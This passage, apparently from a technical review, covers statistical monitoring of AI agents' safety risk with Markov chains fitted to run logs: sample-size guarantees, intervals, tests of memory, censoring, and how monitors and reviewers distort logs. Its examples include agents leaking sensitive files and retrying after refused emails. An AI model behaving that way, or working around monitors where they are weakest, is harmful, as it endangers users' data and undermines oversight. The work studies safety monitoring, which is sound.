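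If τ is 0.001 and the second state is unsafe, the true risk is 0.5. Suppose the learned chain assigns probability 0.0005 to the unsafe exit and 0.0015 to the other. Each probability is off by only 0.0005, but the calculated risk is 0.0005/0.002, or 0.25.

The size of the effect follows from the number of steps that the system spends in the state. If N̂ is the fundamental matrix of the learned chain and r the true risk, then

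r̂(s) − r(s) = Σ N̂(s, i) · Σ (P̂(i, j) − P(i, j)) · r(j),

where the outer sum runs over the transient states i and the inner one over all next states j. The inner sum is the error made in one step from i, and N̂(s, i) is the expected number of steps spent there. In the example, the system spends 500 steps in the first state, and 500 × 0.0005 = 0.25. In the invented chain, moving 0.01 of probability from D→F to D→U adds four percentage points to the risk from D and 1.6 points to the risk of a new run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives a similar formula for planned changes to an agent and recommends checking them with new runs when the entries of N are large.

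A direct count works however long runs stay in the looping state: after 185 complete runs through it, the share that ended unsafe is within 0.1 of the true risk at 95% confidence. Those runs would contain about 92,500 departures. The danger is collecting far fewer departures and then judging the matrix by how accurate each entry is.

ProbGuard's first version, Pro2Guard, had this flaw. Wang and colleagues applied Massart's bound to the transitions out of each state and treated the result as a guarantee for the risk itself. With a margin of 0.05 and 99% confidence, their rule would accept 165 departures from the looping state as enough data even if none was an exit, and there is a 72% chance that none would be. Smoothing would then give the two exits equal probabilities whatever their real ratio, so the calculated risk would be 50%. The current version includes a factor, also from Bazille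 and co-authors, that accounts for the growth of errors.

### Which questions a guarantee can cover

Bazille and co-authors prove that no method can learn a Markov chain from finitely many runs and guarantee a small error for every property in linear temporal logic (LTL) at once. LTL describes properties of a single run, such as "the agent asks for approval before it sends anything".

For example, if a coin's true chance of heads is 0.5 and the learned value is 0.501, the probability that more than 50.05% of the first 100 million tosses are heads is almost 0 for the true coin and almost 1 for the learned chain. An LTL formula can describe this event by listing all the sequences that qualify. Any smaller error in the learned value produces a similar gap over a long enough sequence of tosses.

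A guarantee is much easier to obtain for one question fixed in advance. Bazille and co-authors consider the probability of reaching a failure state from the start state before returning to the start. The invented log fits this form if we add a start state that every run leaves at once and let F lead back to it. The unsmoothed chain then gives the same answer as counting failures, so Massart's bound applies without knowing the chain's transitions. In 1,000 repetitions on each of two three-state systems, the error stayed below 0.1 in 999 and 995 cases, while the theorem guaranteed only 950.

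Their main theorem covers all properties in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes the possible futures from a state. For any two sets of states that CTL formulas can define, it bounds the error in the probability that a run stays in one set until it reaches the other. Reachability is the simplest case. Because the bound covers all these properties at once, an analyst can choose the questions after fitting the chain. The guarantee doesn't cover PCTL requirements, because they contain numerical limits. If the true risk is 4.99% and the estimate is 5.01%, a tiny error reverses the answer to "is the risk below 5%?"

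This theorem applies only if we already know which transitions are possible (the chain's support). If the learned chain leaves out the exit to the unsafe state in the three-state example, it gives a risk of 0 instead of 0.5. Knowing that the exit exists prevents this mistake, but we still don't know how rare the exit is, so the theorem also requires a measure of how easily the chain gets stuck.

### Conditioning

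That measure is the chain's *conditioning*. For a target state such as U, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the states from which the chain can still reach the target, leaving out the target itself. Call this set R.
2. For each state in R, calculate the probability of leaving R within ℓ steps, either by reaching the target or by entering a state that cannot reach it.
3. Take the smallest of these probabilities, Cond, using the smallest ℓ for which it is above zero.
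4. Divide ℓ by Cond.

The error in the probability of reaching the target is then less than η · ℓ/Cond, where η is the largest total error in any row of the matrix. The largest value of ℓ/Cond over all targets is the conditioning number, B. A refined version leaves out states that are certain to reach the target, since they cause no error.

In the invented chain, R for the target U contains W and D. An agent leaves this set in one step with probability 0.15 from W, by finishing, and 0.25 from D. So ℓ = 1, Cond = 0.15 and ℓ/Cond = 6.7. No other target gives a larger value, so B = 6.7. If the absolute errors in each row add up to at most 0.01, no calculated risk is off by more than 0.067. For the looping state with two exits of probability 0.001 each, the conditioning number is 500, and the bound is twice the actual error.

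The theorem is symmetric in the true and learned chains, so an analyst can calculate B from the learned one. The number of departures required from each state grows with B². In the invented chain, a margin of ±0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 10,200 departures from each of W and D. A run leaves D only 1.6 times on average, so about 6,400 runs are needed, compared with 185 for estimating only the overall leak rate.

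The amount of extra data needed can be smaller. On four of the five test systems that Bazille and co-authors built, covering all CTL properties took 4.3 to 7 times as many observed steps as covering one failure property. The fifth system, a model of nine components that break down and get repaired, took far more because the method had to observe many visits to the state in which all nine had failed.

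### What ProbGuard's 30 runs can support

For household agents, Wang and colleagues report conditioning numbers from 1 to 481 and needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, the conditioning numbers are between 10⁷ and 10⁸, because the cars almost never change their abstract state. At 10⁷, the errors in each row would have to total less than 10⁻⁸ to keep the estimated risk within 0.1 of its true value. The researchers therefore used the theorem for a single failure property, which required 185 to 1,016 runs.

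The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, about a sixth of the smallest requirement for driving and an eighteenth of the smallest for household agents. The paper presents the analysis as a calculation of what it would take to certify a model, so the shortfall doesn't contradict its claims, but the risk estimates come without the guarantee. In one driving scenario from the first version, the predicted collision risk was 42%, 47% or 57%, depending on the car's speed and whether another road user with priority was ahead. The direct margin for 30 independent runs is ±25 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish these figures.

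The stopping rule printed in ProbGuard's appendix also counts the conditioning twice, because it divides the permitted error by B and then multiplies the required number of departures by (1.1B)². In the invented chain, this would make the requirement about 40 times larger. The mistake makes the rule more cautious than the underlying theorem requires, so certification looks harder than it should.

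A more serious problem with the driving figures is that ProbGuard's monitor uses the risk from the agent's current state, but the single-failure theorem limits the error only from the start state. Suppose 2% of runs enter a risky state and half of those end in a violation. A log of 185 runs would contain about four that entered the state, and if all four ended safely, the learned risk from there could be zero. The overall risk would be off by only 0.01, well within the guaranteed 0.1, but the monitor would report zero risk in a state from which half the runs end in a violation.

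Bazille and co-authors' proof relies on the start state, and they note that in later states the learned chain's risk generally differs from the share of logged runs that went on to fail. Guaranteeing the accuracy of a direct count from state D would require 185 runs that entered D, or about 460 runs in all. For 95% confidence that the estimates for ten such states are all within 0.1, each state would need 300 runs that entered it. The conditioning theorem avoids this problem because its proof limits the error from every state at once, so it suits ProbGuard's household monitor, given enough runs.

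### Putting an interval around the risk

A developer can also report the uncertainty in the log that exists, whether or not it meets a requirement fixed beforehand. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* offers two methods in TraceToChain, and interval Markov chains provide a third:

- With *Dirichlet posteriors*, the analyst draws a plausible set of probabilities for each row, calculates the risk and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.
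- With *resampling*, also called the bootstrap, the analyst draws whole runs from the log with replacement until there are as many as before, refits the chain and repeats.
- An *interval Markov chain* gives each transition a range instead of a single value. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest risk that any matrix within those ranges can produce.

For the invented log, with α = 1 for the posteriors and a separate 95% range for each transition in the interval chain, the results are approximately:

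| Method | New run | From D |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 2.2% to 12.6% | 5.7% to 29.8% |
| Dirichlet posteriors | 2.8% to 12.2% | 7.2% to 29.2% |
| Resampling whole runs | 2% to 11% | 5% to 27% |
| Interval Markov chain | 1.3% to 18% | 4.7% to 34% |

Dirichlet posteriors are quick to calculate and still work when the log contains no leaks, though the answer then depends heavily on the prior. They treat departures from a state as independent, whereas resampling whole runs preserves any dependence between the steps of a run. However, resampling fails when the log contains no leaks, because every resample also contains none, and an unsmoothed chain then gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

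Resampling can also account for repeated tasks if the analyst draws whole tasks instead of individual runs. In the earlier example, where the six leaks came from two of the 20 tasks, this widens the interval for a new run from 2%–11% to 0%–16%. The lower end reaches 0% because about one resample in eight contains neither of the tasks that leaked.

The interval chain gives the widest result because it lets every transition take its worst value at once. Even so, separate 95% ranges do not give 95% confidence that all of them are right, and correcting for this would widen the result further. The method's strength is that it can include an unobserved transition without a made-up count. None of the 400 observed departures from W went to U, so the probability of W→U could be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence. Using that value, reducing W→F by the same amount and keeping the other estimates unchanged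 raises the risk for a new run from 6% to 9%. The exact binomial interval for a new run needs no such adjustment, because it is based on all observed leaks, whatever their route.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* publishes interval widths only for single transitions in its seven example agents. The median width is about 0.11 with posteriors and 0.08 to 0.10 with resampling, and the widest posterior interval spans 0.34. In the ReAct chain, the probability of succeeding directly from the "wait" state is 0.057, with an interval from 0.007 to 0.153. According to the paper, quantities calculated from the chain inherit these intervals, but the effect of an uncertain transition depends on how often the agent uses it. To find the uncertainty in the risk, the analyst has to recalculate the risk for every posterior draw or resample.

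## Testing whether the agent's behaviour fits a Markov chain

A language model reads the whole history of a run before it picks the next action, so an agent has far more memory than a Markov chain allows. In theory, the modeller could treat the whole history as the state, and the next action would then depend only on the state. But histories hardly ever repeat, so the logs contain too few examples of each state to estimate its transition probabilities. *Automata from Agent Traces* reduced 2,000 coding runs to sequences of about two dozen kinds of event, and 82% of the runs still had a sequence that no other run shared.

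### Why an agent with a long memory can look Markov

An agent's labels can follow a Markov chain quite closely because its tools and task limit what can happen next. In an airline customer-service benchmark, for example, after the agent sends a message, the user must reply before the agent can call a tool.

*Automata from Agent Traces* measured how much earlier events help to predict the next one. The measure is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about the next event in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. SWE-agent and SWE-smith contain coding runs, and Mind2Web contains web-browsing runs:

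| Earlier events known | SWE-agent | SWE-smith | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
| Last one | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Last two | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Last three | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The last event accounts for most of the reduction in uncertainty. For SWE-agent, the event before it removes about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty, and the third-last event removes almost none. The rise from 0.74 to 0.79 for Mind2Web must be estimation error, since extra information can't increase the true uncertainty.

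These averages mostly reflect common moves, so we can learn little from them about rare harms. Suppose some factor earlier in a run determined whether an agent in D had a 30% chance of ever leaking or no chance. Knowing that earlier factor would reduce the uncertainty about the next move from D by only about 0.04 bits.

### Earlier mistakes and longer runs

An agent that has failed and is trying again may behave differently from one on its first attempt, even if both have the same label. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) demonstrated such an effect with a simple task. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a wrong total in one turn did not make the next turn count as wrong.

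They then rewrote the history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The larger this share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, did not. An agent built on a thinking model may therefore avoid this effect.

The experiment also produced evidence against time-homogeneity, since accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with no errors in the history. The size of such shifts can depend on the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of text into the history of models from the same family. The blocks harmed performance much more when the model had to update a counter at every step than when it could do the work within a single step.

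Both studies measured mistakes in simple tasks, not unsafe actions. But if an agent in D has had two emails refused and starts looking for another way to send the file, its risk may be well above 15%. The chain would still estimate the risk at 15%, because the label is still D.

### One state, two kinds of task

Suppose the 40 runs that entered D were split equally between two kinds of task. Of the 20 runs in which the agent prepared reports for clients, 6 (30%) ended in a leak. None of the 20 runs in which it prepared internal summaries did. The pooled chain estimates a 15% risk of a leak for both, which is half the true risk for client reports and a false alarm for internal summaries.

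A test that uses only the labels may be unable to detect this problem, however large the log. If both kinds of task look the same in W and leave D with probability 0.25 at each step, the time spent in D gives no information about the kind of task. The chance of a leak on the next move is then 3.75% at every step, exactly as the pooled chain predicts.

Developers can find the problem if they record the kind of task and compare the two groups. If the risks were equal, a split as uneven as six leaks in one group and none in the other would occur only about 2% of the time. If developers don't know what distinguishes the tasks, they can start each task in D twice. Both runs would leak in 4.5% of these pairs (half of 0.3²), compared with 2.25% if every task had a 15% risk. This is the check for hidden differences that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives for repeated runs.

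The same kind of mixing made SafetyDrift's pooled chain rate the mild level as riskier than the critical level (46.3% against 29.5% within five steps). The separate chains that Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted show how much the risk varies between categories:

| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
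| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from every level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | below 5% from every level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | below 5% from every level |

The pooled 46.3% does not describe any of the four categories. The researchers report that within each category, higher levels again carry higher risk, as expected.

Mixed tasks can also make risk appear to change during a run. Suppose half the runs in D leak with probability 0.1 at each step and the other half never leak. Ignoring runs that finish, the overall leak rate is 5% at the first step. By the eleventh step it is 2.6%, because many of the risky runs have already leaked and left D. An analyst might conclude that agents become more careful over time, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

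The same confusion arises in a debate about how AI agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In 2026 he concluded that this chance declines as a task goes on. The data behind this conclusion are success rates for tasks of different lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that these data can't support it, because a mix of tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curve.

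Zhao then analysed repeated runs of the same tasks, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate declined, and some evidence against a decline for five leading models in the older of two datasets. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The conclusion also depends on a long task behaving like a short one that continues, which cannot be confirmed from these data.

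### Comparing first and second order

In a *second-order* chain, the next state depends on the current state and the one before it. If the previous state doesn't help predict the next one, the second-order probabilities should match the first-order ones, apart from random variation.

For D, the previous state was either W, meaning that the agent has just arrived, or D. Suppose the 160 departures from D split like this:

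| Step in D | to D | to F | to U | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Later | 84 | 30 | 6 | 120 |

If the previous state made no difference, we would expect 30, 8.5 and 1.5 in the first row and 90, 25.5 and 4.5 in the second. The *likelihood-ratio test* measures the difference between the observed counts O and the expected counts E:

G = 2 Σ O · ln(O/E) = 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) ≈ 8.7,

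where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the first-order and second-order chains. The second-order chain has two more free probabilities for D, so we compare G with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This gives p = 0.013. Pearson's chi-squared test, which adds up (O − E)²/E, gives p = 0.034. The two differ noticeably because both are approximations that work poorly with expected counts as low as 1.5.

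The higher log-likelihood alone is not evidence of memory. As *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* points out in its study of how people click through Wikipedia, the likelihood rises with the order of the chain by definition. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) therefore charges for each extra free probability:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

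where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free probabilities. A positive value favours the first-order chain. Here ΔAIC is −8.7 + 4 = −4.7, which favours second order. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the charge of 2 with the logarithm of the number of observations. With 160 departures, the result is +1.4, which favours first order. The evidence for memory in this example is therefore borderline.

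The memory also has little effect on the risk. In the second-order chain, an agent that has just entered D still has a 15% chance of eventually leaking and an 11.4% chance of leaking within five steps. After its first step in D, the eventual risk is 16.7%. Only the risk on the next move changes much, from 3.75% to zero on arrival and 5% later. With four times as many runs in the same proportions, p would fall below one in ten million, but these risks would stay the same. With a quarter as many, p would be 0.34. The p-value therefore depends heavily on the size of the log and is a poor guide to how much the memory matters.

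Another check compares the chain's predictions two steps ahead with the log. The first-order chain predicts that an agent in D will still be there two moves later with probability 0.75², or 56%. In the log, this happened after 84 of the 160 steps in D, or 52.5%. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) used this check and BIC on reasoning models, and the first-order chain had the best BIC in the large majority of runs. But its states were hidden regimes that the researchers inferred, so the result may not apply to logged actions.

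Dhodapkar and Pishori tested SafetyDrift's states with a chi-squared test, which rejected the first-order chain with p below 0.001. They also compared how often chains of different orders predicted the next state correctly:

| Order | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| First | 75.3% |
| Second | 81.6% |
| Third | 83.6% |

They call the improvement modest, but the second-order chain makes about a quarter fewer errors. They do not state whether they measured accuracy on runs that weren't used for fitting. If they didn't, some of the gain comes from having more probabilities to adjust. Combining different categories of task may explain another part, since an agent's previous risk level helps indicate which category its task belongs to. Repeating the test within each category would show how much the history before the current risk level still matters.

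The researchers also built a monitor on a second-order chain, but kept the first-order one. On 72 test runs, both monitors detected 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. This supports using the first-order chain for alarms in these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the chain's probabilities are accurate, because an alarm depends only on whether the estimate is above or below a threshold. For example, a chain that estimates the risk at 46% when the true risk is 85% can still raise the right alarm.

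### Comparing when runs end

A fitted chain also predicts how long runs take to reach each outcome. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the predicted share of runs that have reached an outcome by each step with the share in the log, and measures the largest gap across all steps.

TraceToChain applies the KS test to the runs that ended in success and uses AIC to compare first-order and second-order chains. It accepts the first-order chain only if the KS test gives p above 0.05 and AIC favours first order. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested this procedure on simulated logs. It accepted the chain for all 30 logs generated by a first-order chain with five working states. For 15 logs generated by a second-order chain, AIC detected the violation of the Markov property in all 15, and the KS test detected it in none.

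The timing test can miss memory because the previous state may affect where an agent goes next without much effect on when it finishes. The AIC values for the second-order logs lay between −1,540 and −1,310, though, so the simulated memory was very strong and easy for AIC to detect. The result doesn't show how well AIC would detect weaker memory in a log of ordinary size.

A safety analyst should apply the timing test to unsafe outcomes, because TraceToChain's version does not check when failures happen. If all six leaks in the invented log occurred on the fourth move, the largest gap would be 0.74. With six leaks, a gap must exceed about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect this pattern but miss most subtler ones.

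The test is also better done on runs that were not used to fit the chain. An unsmoothed chain always reproduces the average length of the complete runs used to fit it, for the same reason that it reproduces the share of unsafe ones, so part of its agreement with those runs is automatic.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports a test on held-out data, but the data were simulated, not raw agent logs. For each of seven agent designs, the researchers generated 400 runs from a known absorbing chain and added noise to the features of each step. They fitted a chain to half the runs and predicted the share of the other half that would succeed within each number of steps. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points, and the lowest KS p-value was 0.78. TraceToChain can therefore recover a Markov chain when one produced the data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether real agents behave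 like a Markov chain. The public summaries they used to model the designs lack the necessary details of each step.

### Checking predicted risks on new runs

The most direct test of a risk estimate is *calibration*. If the chain predicts a 15% risk for a group of new runs, about 15% of them should end unsafe. An analyst can fit the chain to part of the log, calculate the risk when each remaining run first enters D, and compare the average prediction with the share of those runs that leaked. Each run should count only once per state, because repeated predictions from the same run all have the same outcome.

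A calibration check tests the risk estimate that the operator will use, so it can detect an error whichever assumption caused it. But it needs many runs. If 40 new runs enter D and the true risk is 15%, anything from 2 to 11 leaks would be unsurprising, so the check could not distinguish a risk of 15% from one of 10% or 20%. SafetyDrift's evaluation reports detection rates and false alarms but no calibration check, so the accuracy of its probabilities is unknown.

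The way the analyst splits the log also affects what the test measures. Dhodapkar and Pishori had about nine runs for each of 40 tasks and split them by run, balancing categories and outcomes. Most tasks would therefore appear in both parts, so the test would measure how well the chain predicts further runs of familiar tasks. Holding back whole tasks would show how well the chain predicts runs of new tasks.

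A pooled estimate can also pass this test and be wrong for every task. In the example with client reports and internal summaries, about 15% of new runs from D would leak, as predicted. Only checking each kind of task separately would show that the rate is 30% for one kind and zero for the other.

### Remedies and the data they need

If the missing history is easy to describe, the best remedy is usually to add it to the state. To account for repeated failures, the developers could split D into three states, for no refusals so far, one, and more than one. The chain remains first-order, so all the earlier calculations still apply, but the estimates for all three states have to come from the 40 runs that entered D. If risk changes with time, the developers can fit separate matrices for early and late steps. In the invented chain, only about 13 of 100 runs are still going after ten steps, so the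 late matrix would be estimated from very few runs.

Fitting a separate chain to each kind of task removes the error from mixing tasks, but it increases sampling error because each chain is fitted to fewer runs. With 20 runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the risk of a leak is 12% to 54% for client reports. For internal summaries, 20 runs without a leak rule out only risks above 14%, so the data barely contradict the pooled estimate of 15%. SafetyDrift's low risk estimates for system administration and code debugging are based on six violations in total. A monitor with separate chains also has to identify the kind of task before it can choose a chain.

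The developers can compromise by combining each group's estimate with the pooled one. If they give the pooled 15% the weight of ten extra runs, the estimates become 25% for client reports and 5% for internal summaries. These are less extreme than the separate estimates and less misleading than the pooled one. The weight is a prior belief, like the constant in smoothing, so they should report results for several weights.

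A higher-order chain doesn't require a theory about which part of the history matters, but the number of probabilities grows quickly with the order. With five working states and two end states, a first-order chain has 30 free probabilities, a second-order chain about 150 and a third-order chain about 750. Any higher-order chain can be rewritten as a first-order chain whose states are short sequences of the original states, as Dhodapkar and Pishori did with 25 pairs of risk levels.

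*Variable-order* models use a long context where the log contains enough examples of it and a short one elsewhere. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, a model that blended contexts of up to five events reduced the uncertainty about the next event from 1.07 to 0.74 bits on new SWE-agent runs, but increased it from 1.24 to 1.31 bits on ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels. Better prediction of the next event also did not always improve prediction of failure, as features based on the last two events lowered the average AUROC for failure by 0.021.

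*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests two alternatives if the tests reject a Markov chain. In a *semi-Markov* model, the chance of leaving a state can depend on how long the agent has been there, which would suit leaks that never happen on arrival in D. In a *hidden Markov model*, an unobserved condition, such as being stuck, affects what the log shows. This model can represent long memory with few probabilities, but the analyst has to choose the number of hidden conditions, and their meaning may be unclear.

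A hidden Markov model can't detect differences between tasks that don't show up in the labels. With one run per task, a log in which half the tasks have a 30% risk and half have none can look exactly like one in which every task has a 15% risk. To tell the two cases apart, the developers would need to record the kind of task or run the same tasks again, since more runs of new tasks would not help.

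If the log is too small for any of these remedies, the developers can count bad runs instead, which gives an average risk over all the tasks and histories in the log.

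## Logs that do not represent the agent in use

The risk estimated from a fitted chain is an average over the logged runs, so it applies to future runs only if they resemble those in the log. Collecting more runs in the same way reduces random error but does not correct for differences between logged and future runs.

### A different mix of tasks

Developers often test agents on tasks chosen for their risk. Dhodapkar and Pishori designed each of SafetyDrift's 40 tasks to include points where a violation could naturally occur. Such tasks are useful for studying violations, but an ordinary office agent may meet these situations less often, so a Markov chain learned from the test logs may overestimate its risk. A trial with a few careful users could lead to an underestimate.

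In the invented log, 40% of runs read sensitive data. Suppose that 80% do so in use, and that the agent behaves as before once it is in D. Only W's row changes. For example, P(W, D) could rise from 0.10 to 0.20 and P(W, F) fall from 0.15 to 0.05. The risk of a new run then doubles:

r(W) = 0.20 · 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.12.

The developers can spot this shift before any run has leaked, because it affects a common move. If 40 of the first 50 runs in use enter D, when the developers would expect about 20 based on the log, the mix has almost certainly changed.

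*Reweighting* corrects the estimate. Each logged run gets a weight equal to the share of its kind in use divided by the share of its kind in the log. The weight is 80/40 = 2 for runs that read sensitive data and 20/60 = ⅓ for the others. The weighted log has 40 · 2 + 60 · ⅓ = 100 runs and 6 · 2 = 12 leaks, which gives 12% again. The estimate still comes from only six leaks in 40 runs, so even if the 80% is exact, the 95% interval is 4.6% to 23.8%.

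The mix of tasks can affect the estimated risk more than anything else in the log. About 52% of SafetyDrift's runs ended in a violation. If we reweight the runs to 70% code debugging, 20% system administration, 5% data handling, and 5% research and communication, the rate falls to 12%. If we instead give data handling 45%, research and communication 45%, and the other two categories 5% each, it rises to 81%.

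The weights are best defined by something fixed before the run starts, such as the kind of task, rather than by whether the run reads sensitive data, which depends partly on the agent. If more runs enter D because a new prompt has made the agent careless, the agent may also be more careless in D, in which case the 12% is too low.

Reweighting also fails if the runs within a group differ in risk and their proportions change. In the earlier example, client reports leaked in 30% of runs and internal summaries in none. The true risk is 18% if all the additional runs that read sensitive data are client reports, and 6% if they are all internal summaries. Weighting the two kinds of task separately would fix this, but reweighting cannot estimate the risk of a kind of task that is missing from the log. If such tasks make up 10% of use and the logged 6% holds for the rest, the overall risk could be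 anywhere from 5.4% to 15.4%, and only new runs can narrow that range.

### Runs cut off before they ended

Agents reach step limits, programs crash and users close the window. Suppose the invented log contains ten more runs, all cut off in D. These runs are *censored*, since nobody knows how they would have ended. The estimate depends on how the analyst treats them:

| Treatment of the ten runs | Risk of a new run | Risk from D |
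|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 5.5% | 12% |
| Delete them | 6.0% | 15% |
| Keep their moves but add no ending | 6.8% | 15% |
| Assume they would all have leaked | 14.5% | 32% |

TraceToChain keeps the moves from the ten runs and adds no ending to them. If those runs made 40 moves from D to D, D's row would contain 200 moves, with 160 back to D, 34 to F and 6 to U. The eventual risk from D would remain 6/40, but the chance of a leak on the next move would fall from 3.75% to 3%, because agents in the log now stay in D for longer. A new run's risk would rise because 50 of the 110 runs reached D. Deleting the ten runs would discard the evidence of the longer stays and of how many runs reached D.

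This treatment is right only if, among runs in D, those cut off were as likely to leak later as those that continued, because the completed runs stand in for the ones cut off. Mao and colleagues similarly assume in their learning method that the length of each observation does not depend on how the system behaves.

A power cut would usually satisfy this condition. A step limit satisfies it if the process is a time-homogeneous Markov chain, since the risk from D is then the same at every step. But if agents keep trying after their emails are refused, and become riskier as they do, a step limit removes risky runs more often than safe ones. Stopping a run because the agent is drafting an email to an outsider violates the condition. If five of the ten stopped runs would have leaked, the true risk from D is 11/50, or 22%.

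*Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that its estimated probabilities of success and failure may be "conservative" when many runs are censored. An estimate that is too low is cautious for the probability of success, but makes the agent look safer than it is for the probability of a leak.

To check whether cut-offs are linked to risk, developers can log the reason for each one and compare the censored runs with completed runs that had spent as long in D. If the censored runs contain more refused emails, for instance, the 15% is doubtful. The developers could then let some of the interrupted runs finish in a sandbox, a closed copy of the system from which no real email can leave. Without those results, they can justify only a range for D, from 12% to 32%.

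### Logs altered by a monitor

A safety monitor can systematically censor runs. If it halts every run that enters D, new logs contain no transitions out of D, so any estimate of the risk from D comes entirely from smoothing. If the software records halted runs as "finished safely", the estimated risk is zero. A monitor that refits its chain to this log would stop intervening, and the leaks would resume.

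Human approval distorts the log less visibly. Suppose 40 runs enter D and six of them would leak if no one intervened. A reviewer stops eight runs, including four of those six. Two of the 32 approved runs leak, a rate of 6.3%. An analyst who took this rate for the agent's risk without a reviewer, which is 15%, would underestimate it by more than half.

The remedy starts with recording what the monitor did at each step. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao, 2024) analyses logs of this kind. In a controlled chain, each *control*, meaning an action by whoever supervises the system, has its own transition matrix, estimated in the usual way from the frequencies of moves made under that control. For the office agent, the controls could be "allow" and "halt". The paper's guarantees require every pair of state and control to recur often enough, so they don't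 cover a monitor that always halts in D, because the pair (D, allow) never occurs. Under favourable conditions, the amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of controls. If the influence of past history on the choice of control fades slowly, the paper's bound on the data required grows with the square of that number.

Developers can restore the missing pair by letting a random tenth of the runs that enter D continue in a sandbox. After 400 runs have entered D, they would have about 40 outcomes, as many as in the original log. The selection has to be random, because letting through only the runs that look harmless would repeat the reviewer's bias. If the monitor blocks only the email, the developers can still count leaks by recording each blocked attempt as an attempted leak.

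### New models, prompts and tools

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can shift when its prompts, tools or environment change. The old counts then describe an agent that is no longer in use. Suppose the log has grown to 1,000 runs, of which 400 entered D and 60 of those leaked. An update then raises the leak rate among runs that enter D to 40%. After 250 more runs, another 100 have entered D and 40 of those have leaked. The pooled estimate is 100/500, or 20%, which is half the true rate.

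The simplest protection is to record the version of the model, prompt and tools with every run, and to start new counts when any of them changes. The old estimate can serve as a prior, given only as much weight as a few new runs.

Could developers skip this when they only swap the model? Dhodapkar and Pishori provide a small test. They ran Claude Haiku, a smaller relative of the Claude Sonnet model behind SafetyDrift's main log, on 20 of their tasks:

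| Measure | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 19 | 182 |
| Violations in data handling | 60% | 60% |
| Violations in research and communication | 100% | 100% |
| Violations in system administration | 0% | 2% |
| Violations in code debugging | 0% | 5% |
| Chance of moving from mild to violated | 11.6% | 11.9% |

The researchers consider this consistent with tasks and tools affecting the risk more than the model does, though they say that 19 runs are too few for statistical significance. Each category has about five runs, so Haiku's 60% means three runs out of five, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 15% to 95%. Both models also come from the same developer. This evidence is too weak to justify reusing a chain for a new model. The table is better evidence of the effect of task selection, since Sonnet's violation rate in data handling was 60% on these five tasks and 80% on all ten.

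Some changes come without a version number, since a provider may update a hosted model without notice or a website may change its layout. An analyst can allow for such changes with a *sliding window*, which keeps only the most recent runs. *Subjective Logic-based Identification of Markov Chains and Its Application to CAV's Safety* (2019) describes a method that compares the estimate from the window with the earlier estimate, then merges the two if they agree and discards the earlier one if they don't.

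That comparison takes many runs when harms are rare. Suppose the original log has six leaks in 40 runs through D, and the window has eight in 20. If the underlying leak rate had not changed, a difference at least this unlikely would still occur about 5% of the time. The evidence of a change is therefore borderline after 20 runs through D, or about 50 runs in all, even though the observed leak rate has risen from 15% to 40%.

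*Fading* gradually reduces the weight of old data. *aHUGIN* (2013), which presents a system for probabilistic networks, multiplies the weight of the old sample by a factor q, slightly below 1, whenever a new case arrives. In the long run, the data count for at most 1/(1 − q) cases. For runs through D, a limit of 40 gives a q of 0.975, and a run loses half its weight after about 27 more runs. If the leak rate jumped from 15% to 40%, the estimate would average 21% after ten new runs through D and 31% after 40. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies similar decay to Dirichlet counts to follow a model whose behaviour changes during training.

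A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer leaks. If 1% of runs through D leak, a window of 40 such runs contains no leak about two times out of three, and the unsmoothed estimate is then zero. *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards* (Gajane, Ortner and Auer, 2018) derives the window size that minimises lost reward for a program learning in a changing environment. That size may not suit someone watching for rare harms.

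Change-point detection estimates when behaviour changed, so that the analyst can split the log there. The Bayesian version needs an assumption about how long behaviour usually stays the same. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) explains that, in its formulation, without this assumption the most likely explanation would be a change after every observation. It also notes that only later observations can distinguish a real change from a few odd observations. Three leaks in a row may be a coincidence or the start of a worse period, and an operator may have to decide before knowing which.

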